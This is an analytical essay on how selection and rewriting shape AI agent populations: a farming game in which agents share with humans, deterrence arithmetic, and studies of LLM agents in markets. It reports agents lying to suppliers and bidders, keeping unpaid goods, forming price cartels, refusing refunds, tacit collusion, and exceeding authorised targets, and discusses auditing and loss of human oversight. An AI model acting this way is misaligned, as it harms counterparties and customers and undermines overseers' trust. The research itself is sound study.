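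*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, concludes that people's control over an economy run by machines will depend on how much of their effort they devote to monitoring and verification. Huxiu reports that for AI that improves itself, verification made up between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the cost. If thorough checks mainly protect future consumers, a company's present customers may not pay extra for them. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI firms may manipulate the information they give to regulators, as financial firms tend to do in stress tests. An auditor who relied on such information could have very precise readings and still miss the bias.

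## Agents that share with humans against agents that expand

Agents that constantly deal with one another may notice things that buyers and auditors miss. Chassang asks whether they could use this knowledge to keep a population of agents serving people even after people lose control of it. The model is a farming game in which no agent can make the final product alone, so one agent can punish another by refusing to trade with it.

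### The farming game

Half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. In each period an agent plants its crop, meets a random grower of the other crop and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each makes beer; otherwise neither does. Each agent then sends a share $s$ of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close every period, and the new farms that replace them go to existing agents, with better odds for those that invested more. A new farm follows the same rules as the agent that won it.

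No agent in the game steals or uses force. Every farm counts equally, so the question is how much the agents together leave for people, not whether one agent becomes powerful.

With every harvest set at one unit, the fitness of an agent of type $x$ in a population $\mu$ is

$$f(x,\mu)=\sum_{x'}\mu(x')\,(1-s(x))\,\bar{\tau}(x,x')$$

Here $\mu(x')$ is the fraction of the population of type $x'$, and $\bar{\tau}(x,x')$ is 1 if the two types trade with each other and 0 if they don't. Fitness is therefore the chance of a successful trade multiplied by the fraction of beer the agent keeps for expansion.

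If everyone trades with everyone, only the second factor matters. An agent that shares half its beer has a fitness of 0.5, and a selfish agent, which shares nothing, has 1. An agent that shares 40 per cent has a fitness of 0.6, so selection favours small cuts in sharing as well as large ones. Suppose 40 per cent of farms change hands each period, and one farm in 100 is initially selfish while the others share half. Selfish farms would be the majority after 15 periods, according to the replicator equation.

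Sharing with humans is harder to sustain than most forms of cooperation. One explanation of why people punish free riders is that groups that punish them cooperate better and outgrow their neighbours. Chassang points out that sending beer to humans doesn't help the agents even as a group, so a population of sharers gains no such advantage.

### Rules about whom to trade with

Chassang first assumes a very large population and calls it stable if it returns to its original mix after a few invaders arrive. Altruists, which share but trade with anyone, fail this test because selfish invaders grow faster than they do.

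Enforcers share and refuse to trade with agents that do not. This keeps out selfish agents, but not altruists, who share and trade with everyone. An altruist among enforcers trades as often as they do and keeps as much, so nothing removes it. If a few selfish agents are present, it does better than the enforcers because it turns no trade away. Altruists can therefore become common. At a sharing rate of one half, selfish agents can invade once altruists run more than half the farms. Selfish agents can trade only with altruists and one another, but they keep twice as much of the beer as agents that share.

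A stricter rule might require partners to be enforcers too, and another might require partners to follow that stricter rule. Proposition 1 shows that no finite chain of such rules is enough. Nobody checks whether partners follow the last rule in the chain, so an agent can drop it without penalty. The rule before it then becomes the last, and agents can drop that one too. By contrast, an entirely selfish population is stable. A newcomer that shares grows more slowly than the others, and one that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

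The chain needs a rule that covers itself. Chassang's norm enforcers share, and they refuse any partner that lacks their full set of rules, including this one. An agent that drops any part of the set loses its trade. Proposition 2 states that a population of norm enforcers is stable. If invaders make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the population, a norm enforcer's fitness is $(1-s)(1-\epsilon)$, while invaders can trade only among themselves and have a fitness of at most $\epsilon$. The norm enforcers win whenever

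$$\epsilon < \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

which is one third when they share half their beer.

### Repeated mutation in a finite population

That result covers only one small invasion. In practice agents might keep changing, and a finite population could accumulate selfish members by chance. Chassang therefore fixes the number of agents at $N$, replaces one at a time, and gives every agent the same small chance of switching between being a norm enforcer and being selfish.

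When switches are very rare, the population spends almost all its time in one of two states, entirely norm enforcers or entirely selfish. The time it spends in each depends on how easily a single mutant takes over. The probabilities that one selfish mutant takes over from norm enforcers, and that one norm enforcer takes over from selfish agents, are

$$\varphi_{S|E}=\left(\frac{1}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}, \qquad \varphi_{E|S}=\left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}$$

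With ten agents ($N = 10$) and a sharing rate of one half ($s = 1/2$), the probability of a takeover is $(2/3)^9$, or about 1 in 38, for selfish agents and $(1/3)^9$, or about 1 in 19,700, for norm enforcers. Takeovers by selfish agents are therefore $2^9 = 512$ times as likely, and norm enforcers hold the population for 1/513 of the time, or about 0.2 per cent. Proposition 3 gives the general formula for their share of time as $(1-s)^{N-1}/\left(1+(1-s)^{N-1}\right)$.

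| Share of beer sent to humans | Time held by norm enforcers, 10 agents | Time held by norm enforcers, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | effectively zero |
| 10% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 48% | 27% |

If sharing had no downside, norm enforcers and selfish agents would each dominate the population half the time. When norm enforcers share half the beer, they do better than selfish agents only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

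The formula describes the very long run, which could take an enormous amount of time to reach. With 100 agents and a sharing rate of one half, a lone selfish mutant would have about a 4 in a billion billion chance of taking over. A large population of norm enforcers would collapse soon only if many agents changed at about the same time.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers lose because they keep sharing and refusing trade when outnumbered. Chassang's pragmatic norm enforcers share and refuse trade only when enough others do the same. In one numerical example, they share nothing and trade with anyone while they make up less than half of the population. Between 50 and 85 per cent, they trade only with one another but still share nothing. Above 85 per cent, they begin to share, and at 95 per cent they share half their beer.

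Under these rules, pragmatic enforcers never do worse than selfish agents. When they are a minority, they behave like selfish agents and grow at the same rate. When they make up 60 per cent of the population, a pragmatic enforcer finds a willing partner 60 per cent of the time and a selfish agent only 40 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, pragmatic enforcers give away a quarter of their beer and still have a fitness of 0.675, compared with 0.1 for selfish agents.

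By Proposition 4, such a population spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic, provided that agents exclude others only when they have at least half the farms and start sharing late enough. If the maximum sharing rate is one half, they must wait for a two-thirds majority before sharing. With ten agents and the thresholds above, the method that gave 0.2 per cent for norm enforcers gives about 99 per cent for pragmatic agents.

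This figure assumes that agents lose and regain their principles equally often. Chassang considers that optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes the related point that DNA mutations are random and roughly reversible, while an AI system that redesigns itself changes in a particular direction. If agents lost the pragmatic rules 100 times as often as they regained them, the 99 per cent in the example would fall to about 49 per cent.

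This resilience also has a drawback for people, who receive nothing until pragmatic enforcers hold 85 per cent of the farms. The proposition covers only two kinds of agent. Chassang finds that pragmatic enforcement still does much better than the alternatives when unconditional altruists are also present. Neither version includes an agent that looks like a pragmatic enforcer but never shares.

### A simulation with 100 farms

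Chassang also ran the game with OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in each round. An agent's rules were written as a constitution of at most ten plain-English principles, which its trading partners could read. The constitution was also the agent's only memory, so agents had to use the same list to record which colours of seed grew best.

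All 100 farms in a run began with the same constitution. The altruists' constitution required them to return at least half their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers also had to reject partners not committed to returning at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers had to reject partners that were not selective about their own partners, a rule that referred to itself.

The pragmatic version was milder than the theory. Its agents returned half their beer if their partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. They learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round, and they applied their full trading restrictions only if that share was above 40 per cent.

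The table gives averages over ten runs for each constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer to humans | Total beer to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement helped humans but also wasted crops. Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share of their beer than simple enforcers did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). But they refused so many trades that humans received almost the same amount of beer as they did from simple enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but delivered about a quarter more beer to humans, a borderline significant difference (p of about 0.05).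 For comparison, humans would have received about 8,500 units if the altruists had kept sharing half of what they made.

The share going to humans declined under all four constitutions. In rounds 80 to 100, it averaged about 6 per cent across the first three treatments. It stayed higher among pragmatic enforcers than in the other two enforcement treatments throughout. Few agents became purely selfish all at once. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans, but their commitments to humans had weakened, become conditional, or been replaced by notes about seeds.

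By the end of the runs, agents had largely stopped sharing and humans were receiving little, but agents were still refusing to trade with many partners. An enforcement rule can therefore keep reducing output after it has stopped protecting anyone.

The pattern held in ten runs of each treatment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The shares were 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 per cent, in the same order as in the table. Chassang also ran each treatment with gpt-5-mini, once for each of two methods of rewriting the constitutions. Pragmatic enforcers did best under both methods, but norm enforcers did worse than simple enforcers under one.

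### Loss by selection and loss by rewriting

Agents in the simulation could stop sharing for two reasons. The first was selection, because farms that shared less won more new farms. The second was that the model rewrote the constitutions after every round, which falls under the second term of the Price equation. For each farm, the model had a 25 per cent chance of overwriting one of the constitution's ten slots, some of them empty, with a principle based only on the latest round. It then revised every farm's whole constitution, with instructions to preserve existing principles and add new observations.

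A rough calculation suggests that rewriting could explain most of the decline in sharing. Each round, a farm has a 25 per cent chance of overwriting one of its ten slots, so any particular principle has a 2.5 per cent chance of disappearing. Without selection, half the farms would lose their sharing principle within about 27 rounds, and only 8 per cent would still have it after 100. If farms without it shared nothing and never recovered it, humans would receive about 18 per cent of the beer over the whole run and 5 per cent in rounds 80 to 100. The altruists' actual average was 13.9 per cent, and the late average across the first three treatments was about 6 per cent.

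The real process was more complicated. The model may have shared some beer without being told to, and it may have occasionally reinvented the principle. One gpt-5-mini run is weak evidence against the calculation. In that run the model overwrote only filled slots, which put a short constitution at greater risk, yet altruists gave 19.1 per cent to humans, compared with 16.3 per cent under the usual method.

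Comparing the treatments does not settle the matter either. All of them used the same rewriting process, so the advantage of enforcement might come from its effect on selection. But the enforcers' trading rule also mentions returning beer to humans, which might have led the model to share even after the main principle was gone.

The model rewriting the principles saw how much each farm had invested and how many new farms it had won, so it could learn that investing led to more new farms and revise the principles to encourage it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, treat this kind of inherited learning as a separate mechanism from selection. They show that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted behaviour is rare at the start, whereas learning does not have to wait for rare individuals to multiply. Letting agents generate and test many variants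 of themselves speeds adaptation further, but if the test measures the wrong thing, they reach the wrong behaviour sooner. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) similarly distinguishes between a single agent that drifts as it learns from its own rewards and a bad strategy that spreads by imitation.

A run without selection would separate the two causes. It would keep all the rewriting but hand out new farms at random, much as Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random in their neutral condition. None of Chassang's treatments does this.

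Rewriting and selection call for different remedies. If rewriting is the cause, developers could prevent agents from editing the sharing principle. This would do little against selection once some agents lacked the principle, because each of them would still win more farms than an agent that shared.

Heavy rewriting also helps explain why norm enforcers failed within 100 rounds, although the theory suggests that 100 of them could resist single mutants almost indefinitely. About five farms a round would lose either their sharing principle or the rule requiring selective partners. Norm enforcers can withstand invaders on up to a third of the farms, and the altered farms would quickly reach that limit unless selection removed them almost as fast as they appeared.

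### Cooperation between agents in earlier experiments

Researchers had already seen cooperation both grow and collapse among language-model agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which one agent decides how much of its wealth to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its wealth. Agents never met the same partner twice. A donor could see what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's previous partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

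Twelve agents played twelve rounds per generation. The richest six survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer. Those on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly, and those on GPT-4o gave less and less.

Even Claude's success depended on how much the first generation of agents gave. They gave between 50 and 54 per cent on average in the three runs that succeeded, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations below some threshold of initial cooperation end up in mutual distrust. Chassang's norm enforcers have a similar tipping point, at a two-thirds majority.

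Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish recipients by spending money to destroy twice as much of the recipient's money. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, but ended up richer on average with the option than without it. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and made one another poorer.

This experiment also makes it hard to separate selection from rewriting. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that such a bias might explain some of the change, but they did not test for it. They also told the agents that the best half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection.

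The most important difference between Vallinder and Hughes's game and Chassang's farming game is who receives the gifts. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, agents give money to other agents and it doubles on the way, so a generous population grows rich, whereas agents in the farming game lose whatever they give to humans. Evidence that agents learn to cooperate with one another is therefore not evidence that they will keep sharing with people, and agents that cooperate well might expand faster together.

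The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the ranking of developers has not lasted. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative, although GPT-4o had come last in the earlier study. From an even start, cooperative agents took over more often than any other kind in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. When two-thirds of the agents began as aggressive and moves sometimes went wrong, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, about as often as expected by chance.

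Cooperation is harder to maintain in large anonymous groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who copied the set-ups of higher earners. In a game about contributing to a common fund, 40 per cent of users kept their agents on public-spirited instructions when the agents played in groups of 4, but only 11 per cent did in groups of 64. On a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, the smaller groups scored 65 per cent and the larger ones 4 per cent. Agents could see how many others had contributed but not which ones, so they could not single out free riders.

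Rules also need someone to enforce them. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that evolved in groups of agents with rules that agents reached by discussion. One evolved rule required an agent to spend one of its own tokens to punish any player that had contributed too little. One rule reached by discussion set a minimum contribution, and shortfalls were supposed to be corrected automatically, but the simulation contained nobody to correct them.

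### What enforcement between agents requires

Most of Chassang's argument depends on the assumption that agents can read one another's constitutions. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, but Chassang notes that outsiders cannot easily check whether a model applies such a document to each decision. In the simulation, agents judged the text of their partners' constitutions and did not check the beer those partners delivered, so an agent could in principle keep the right wording while giving less. Chassang suggests that enforcers could instead judge partners by their past conduct, but noisy records would let small deviations through, as in Ely and Szentes's market.

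Chassang proposes training agents to recognise bad conduct in others, preserve the evidence and report it to people in a usable form. This would add a penalty that does not depend on refusing trade, but only if people still had the power to act on the reports.

The game assumes that they don't. Chassang gives humans control over the first constitutions and nothing afterwards, so agents gain nothing by pleasing people. Lo and Zhao find that the outcome changes if people can reward the AI systems that help them. When people support all systems equally, selection never favours helping, even if it makes people richer and more generous to AI, because unhelpful systems receive the same benefits. It favours helping fully if

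$$(2a-1)B \geq c$$

where $c$ is the fraction of its growth that a system gives up by helping, $B$ is the reward as a fraction of normal growth, and $a$ is the probability that people judge a system correctly. If a system gave up half its growth and people judged correctly 90 per cent of the time, the reward would have to be worth at least 62.5 per cent of normal growth.

The pace of the simulation is also artificial. Chassang chose high rates of turnover (40 per cent) and rewriting (25 per cent) to reduce the computing needed, so 100 rounds do not correspond to any number of months or years. Slower rewriting would give enforcers more time to exclude each altered agent before the next one appeared.

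Refusing to trade works as a punishment only if the other agent needs a partner. Chassang accepts that agents cannot discipline one another this way once a few of them control production. An agent that had accumulated enough to grow both barley and hops could make its own beer, so it would no longer need to follow its neighbours' rules.

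## Whether competition keeps agents within the rules

An agent rich enough to ignore its neighbours still has to deal with courts, auditors and customers. Whether they keep it within the rules depends on how much it would gain by breaking the rules and how much it would lose if somebody noticed.

### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose that compliant agents' holdings grow at a rate $g_c$ each period and violators' holdings at a higher rate $g_v$. In each period the authorities catch and remove a fraction $d$ of the violators. Counting all violators' holdings together, breaking the rules pays in the long run unless

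$$(1+g_v)(1-d) < 1+g_c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{g_v-g_c}{1+g_v}$$

If compliant agents' wealth grows by 5 per cent each period and violators' by 7 per cent, the violators' share of wealth will shrink only if the authorities remove more than 0.02/1.07, or about 1.9 per cent, of violators each period. At a removal rate of 1 per cent, the authorities would catch 63 per cent of the original violators within 100 periods, but the survivors' faster growth would more than make up for the loss. Violators who started with 1 per cent of all wealth would hold half of it after about 520 periods.

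A fine works like a partial removal, so smaller penalties require more frequent detection.

| Share of holdings lost when caught | Violators the authorities must catch each period |
|---|---|
| 100% (removal) | 1.9% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | No rate is high enough |

Delay also helps violators. If a period is a week and auditors check once a year, their advantage compounds for 52 weeks between audits. The annual audit would have to catch and remove about 62 per cent of violators to have the same effect as removing 1.9 per cent a week.

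The condition assumes that compliant agents stay compliant. If 1 per cent of them started breaking the rules each period, about 3.8 per cent of violators would have to be removed for compliant agents to keep most of the wealth.

### Learning to break the rules

Agents may start breaking rules because training or their own experience rewards it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news events. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

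The table shows that variant's results on new products, candidates and events. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
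| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify its material. But the absolute rates stayed low, and the link between misleading messages and success was inconsistent. Qwen's pitches became more misleading and won almost no extra sales, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation from Qwen, which makes the trade-off between success and honesty look stronger than it is.

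Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not test whether they would still prefer them if they knew which claims were false.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract. Each knew its true skills, costs and timelines, but the client, a GPT-4o agent, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions once. A GPT-4o auditor compared the bidders' statements with the facts but never intervened.

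When the instructions did not mention deception, the average win rate across six models rose from 6 to 37 per cent after the revision. The share of sessions with at least one false claim rose from 88 to 94 per cent, and the share of turns containing one rose from 48 to 63 per cent. Before the revision, the agents already lied in most sessions but lost nearly all of them, so some of the improvement probably came from better persuasion, though more frequent lying may also have helped.

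Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment had only one round of revision and no population for honest newcomers to invade. When they told agents to favour honesty, Gemini won every contract, but its false claims rose to more than five a session, compared with about 3.7 when agents revised their instructions freely. Ying and colleagues interpret this as more intense rhetoric, although their measure counts deceptive claims. The result therefore can't show whether an honest bidder would have won.

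The client in these scenarios never found out whether the winner could do the work, so bidders lost no future business by lying, and the $d$ in the deterrence condition was zero.

Agents can also learn conduct that harms customers without clearly breaking a rule. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents sold competing products. Each could see the other's prices but not its costs or profits, and they could not communicate. After they had traded in four markets of 30 periods each, a language model studied the records and rewrote the advice given to both sellers. After three rewrites, each seller's profit was closer to what it would have earned under a monopoly (p = 0.03), although total profit had not changed significantly. The sellers had charged more than the competitive price from the start. The new advice made prices steadier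 and the split of profit more even, partly by having sellers follow a rival's price rises while keeping a constant discount.

Competition law mostly targets agreements, and sellers who only watch and follow one another's prices usually do nothing illegal. An agent could therefore learn to price this way and stay within the law. Tian's set-up is closer to being illegal, because one adviser wrote the strategy for both competitors with their combined profit in mind.

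In each of these experiments, a model or its instructions changed in response to feedback, and no dishonest agent replaced an honest one. Pilgrim and colleagues draw the same contrast between Ying's self-revising agents and selection in their own market. The experiments are therefore evidence about how often compliant agents become violators, not about whether violators then spread. Even if violators are removed, a developer whose training rewards misleading claims will keep producing new violators.

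### Profit and honesty in Vending-Bench

Profit-scored tests let researchers compare earnings and conduct across models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email and sets prices. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

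In an arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs, a safety-testing company, published results and an account of each model's behaviour in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The balances below are averages from runs in which each model played alone.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
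|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

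The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, was honest, so success in this test doesn't require dishonesty. The other models in the table all misbehaved, and a buyer would have little financial reason to choose Astra over GPT-6 Sol. A year's run cost $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, which reduces Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380. A buyer with a limited budget for model fees could run seven copies of Sol for the price of one Astra.

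Better-behaved Claude models have tended to earn less. Opus 4.6 beat two rivals in early 2026 with $8,017, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it promised a customer a refund and then did not pay. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) rates Opus 4.8 as more aligned than several earlier Claude models but much worse at the test than Opus 4.7. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned 17 per cent less than Opus 5, but that difference of about $1,950 is smaller than the margin of $2,094 either way that the leaderboard gives for Opus 5's average.

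Timidity could explain some of the lower earnings. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after suspecting throughout the year that it was in a test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its behaviour in the test may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a real business.

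Some of the lies saved money. Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 a can when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, though a real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice.

The arena had no working enforcement either. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could complain to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act, and never did. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. In a real market, the price agreement would probably have been illegal, and customers gained when a model broke it.

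Success in the simulation has not yet carried over to real trade. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent businesses and run them in the real world. By December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales between them, and all had lost money. With so little income, they provide no evidence on whether honesty is profitable.

### Liability, audits and customers

Liability can make violations unprofitable if, as in the A-corp proposal, the violator has assets to lose. Accumulating assets may therefore support compliance. Liability is a weaker deterrent when an agent is close to ruin. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools agents use, and that the options available to them were often harmful, such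 as activity on the dark web. A fine cannot deter a business that is about to close anyway. Making the owner liable would help only if the owner has money and the law does not limit the claim to what is left in the business.

Audits affect the other half of the condition, the chance of being caught. The auditor in Ying and colleagues' experiment could identify false claims because it saw each bidder's private profile. The agents also identified all of their own deception when they reviewed their statements, unless the researchers had steered the revision towards deceiving, in which case Gemini missed about a third of it. An auditor with access to the facts and the power to cancel contracts could therefore have completely changed the incentives, at least for agents that had not yet learned to excuse their lies.

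Tests before release are a weaker substitute. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Days later, Andon Labs published its account of the cartels and broken agreements. Both accounts may be accurate, since a standard test might not include a year of competition for money. Continued audits of working agents would be more likely to find conduct that appears only under such pressure, but they would still miss violations small enough to pass as mistakes, for the reason Ely and Szentes found in their market for machines.

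Customers who avoid cheats can remove the extra growth that cheating brings. Refusing a $2 refund loses money if it drives away a regular customer who would have brought in more than $2 of profit. If enough customers react this way, violators may grow no faster than compliant agents, even if the authorities catch no one. In the simulated market of *Diagon*, agents that paid their contractors fairly tended to finish richer, which fits this account. Vending-Bench may underestimate the effect, because Andon Labs lists the season, weather, day of the week and price among the influences on sales, but not how the operator treated earlier customers.

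Developers advertise their models' good conduct. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promotes the model as its most aligned. GPT-6 Astra also earned the most in Vending-Bench. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

However, that test measures whether an agent respects limits set for it, which buyers have reason to want. Lying to a supplier harms someone else and may save the buyer money. Buyers will therefore tend to choose agents that are loyal to them but not necessarily honest with everyone else. Suppliers can protect themselves by refusing to deal with an agent that has cheated them, but only if they can recognise it next time.

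### Agents designed to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build AI agents to obey human laws, because people use computers to break the law and capable agents could do the same. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies their central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, so that an agent could be accountable without gaining a person's full rights.

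O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before governments give agents government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. This proposal matters most when the principal wants the law broken. In business, an agent held to the same standard would refuse an order to invent a rival's quote. Without a legal requirement to meet that standard, some companies that hoped to give such orders would look for a less scrupulous agent.

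Unlike deterrence, designing agents to refuse to break the law does not depend on catching violators. If every agent refuses, there are no violators for selection to favour. But this lasts only while every developer uses the design and it survives later training. In the example of 5 and 7 per cent growth, if there were no enforcement and one developer left the design out, its agents could start with a thousandth of all wealth and hold half after about 370 periods. El and Zou's results suggest that instructions to be truthful may fail when training rewards persuasion. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step that leaves many important questions open.

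### When compliance lasts

The rule-abiding accumulator can be a stable type in a business where violations leave records and the owner has assets at stake. An agent that manages a licensed investment fund might fit this description if an auditor receives its trades every week and the fund would lose its licence for a serious violation. The auditor would not need to catch many violators if cheating added only a couple of percentage points to growth. If cheating doubled the fund's money in a week, even a 40 per cent weekly removal rate would be too low.

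An agent that bargains by email with a stream of strangers has less reason to follow the rules. It may never deal with the same supplier twice, a false quote is hard to disprove, and its owner benefits from the lower price. If its developer also retrains it on the deals that saved the most money, each new version may lie a little more often. Such an agent is likely to comply only until it learns that lying works or a less scrupulous agent undercuts it.

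Growth could make the rules either more or less of a constraint on an agent. A larger agent has more to lose and attracts more scrutiny, but it can also lobby to legalize profitable violations.

The calculation also changes when many violators run on the same model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 copies in use, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of being caught in a given period. If the authorities removed only the copy they caught, breaking the rules would be well worth the risk. If the developer withdrew all 1,000 as soon as anyone caught one, each copy would have about a 10 per cent chance of removal per period, far above the 1.9 per cent threshold.

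## Human control over which AI systems are copied

A developer that can withdraw a thousand copies of a model when one misbehaves can also decide which models are copied. Critics of the evolutionary argument about AI think this power largely answers it, because people who guide selection can favour tame systems over greedy ones. They were replying to Hendrycks, who predicts that selection will favour selfish agents. Their reply may be weaker against the argument that selection favours law-abiding agents that accumulate resources, because the people guiding selection may want their agents to do so.

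### Why Hendrycks expects selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development even though people build the systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an organism's or a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. A lion that kills another male's cubs bears them no malice, but lions that do this leave more offspring because the cubs' mother is ready to mate sooner. By the same standard, an AI system that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed is often behaving selfishly.

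The second claim rests on competition between companies and between militaries. In Hendrycks's account, a company at first checks its AI's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, it stops checking and gives the AI vaguer instructions, a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies that delegate less lose business to those that delegate more, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Once AI systems run the projects that develop their successors, people have less control over each new generation, and several generations could pass in minutes. Hendrycks concedes that coordination could prevent this competition, but it would have to be global and unprecedented.

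People make all the early decisions in this story, and each decision is sensible for the company that makes it. Hendrycks therefore accepts that humans choose which systems to copy, but he expects competition to leave them little real choice.

### Guided and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution but think this proves little, because the conditions are a minimum that populations can meet to very different degrees. They compare populations using Darwinian spaces, an idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Each dimension is a feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves, or how far their success depends on their own traits rather than on accident. Some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution,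 while others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction.

The table places AI agents on four of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

| Dimension | Paradigm case in nature | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small edits, but also complete redesigns |
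| Where traits come from | One or two parents | Earlier versions, competitors and published research |
| What does the selecting | Blind natural processes | People with some foresight |

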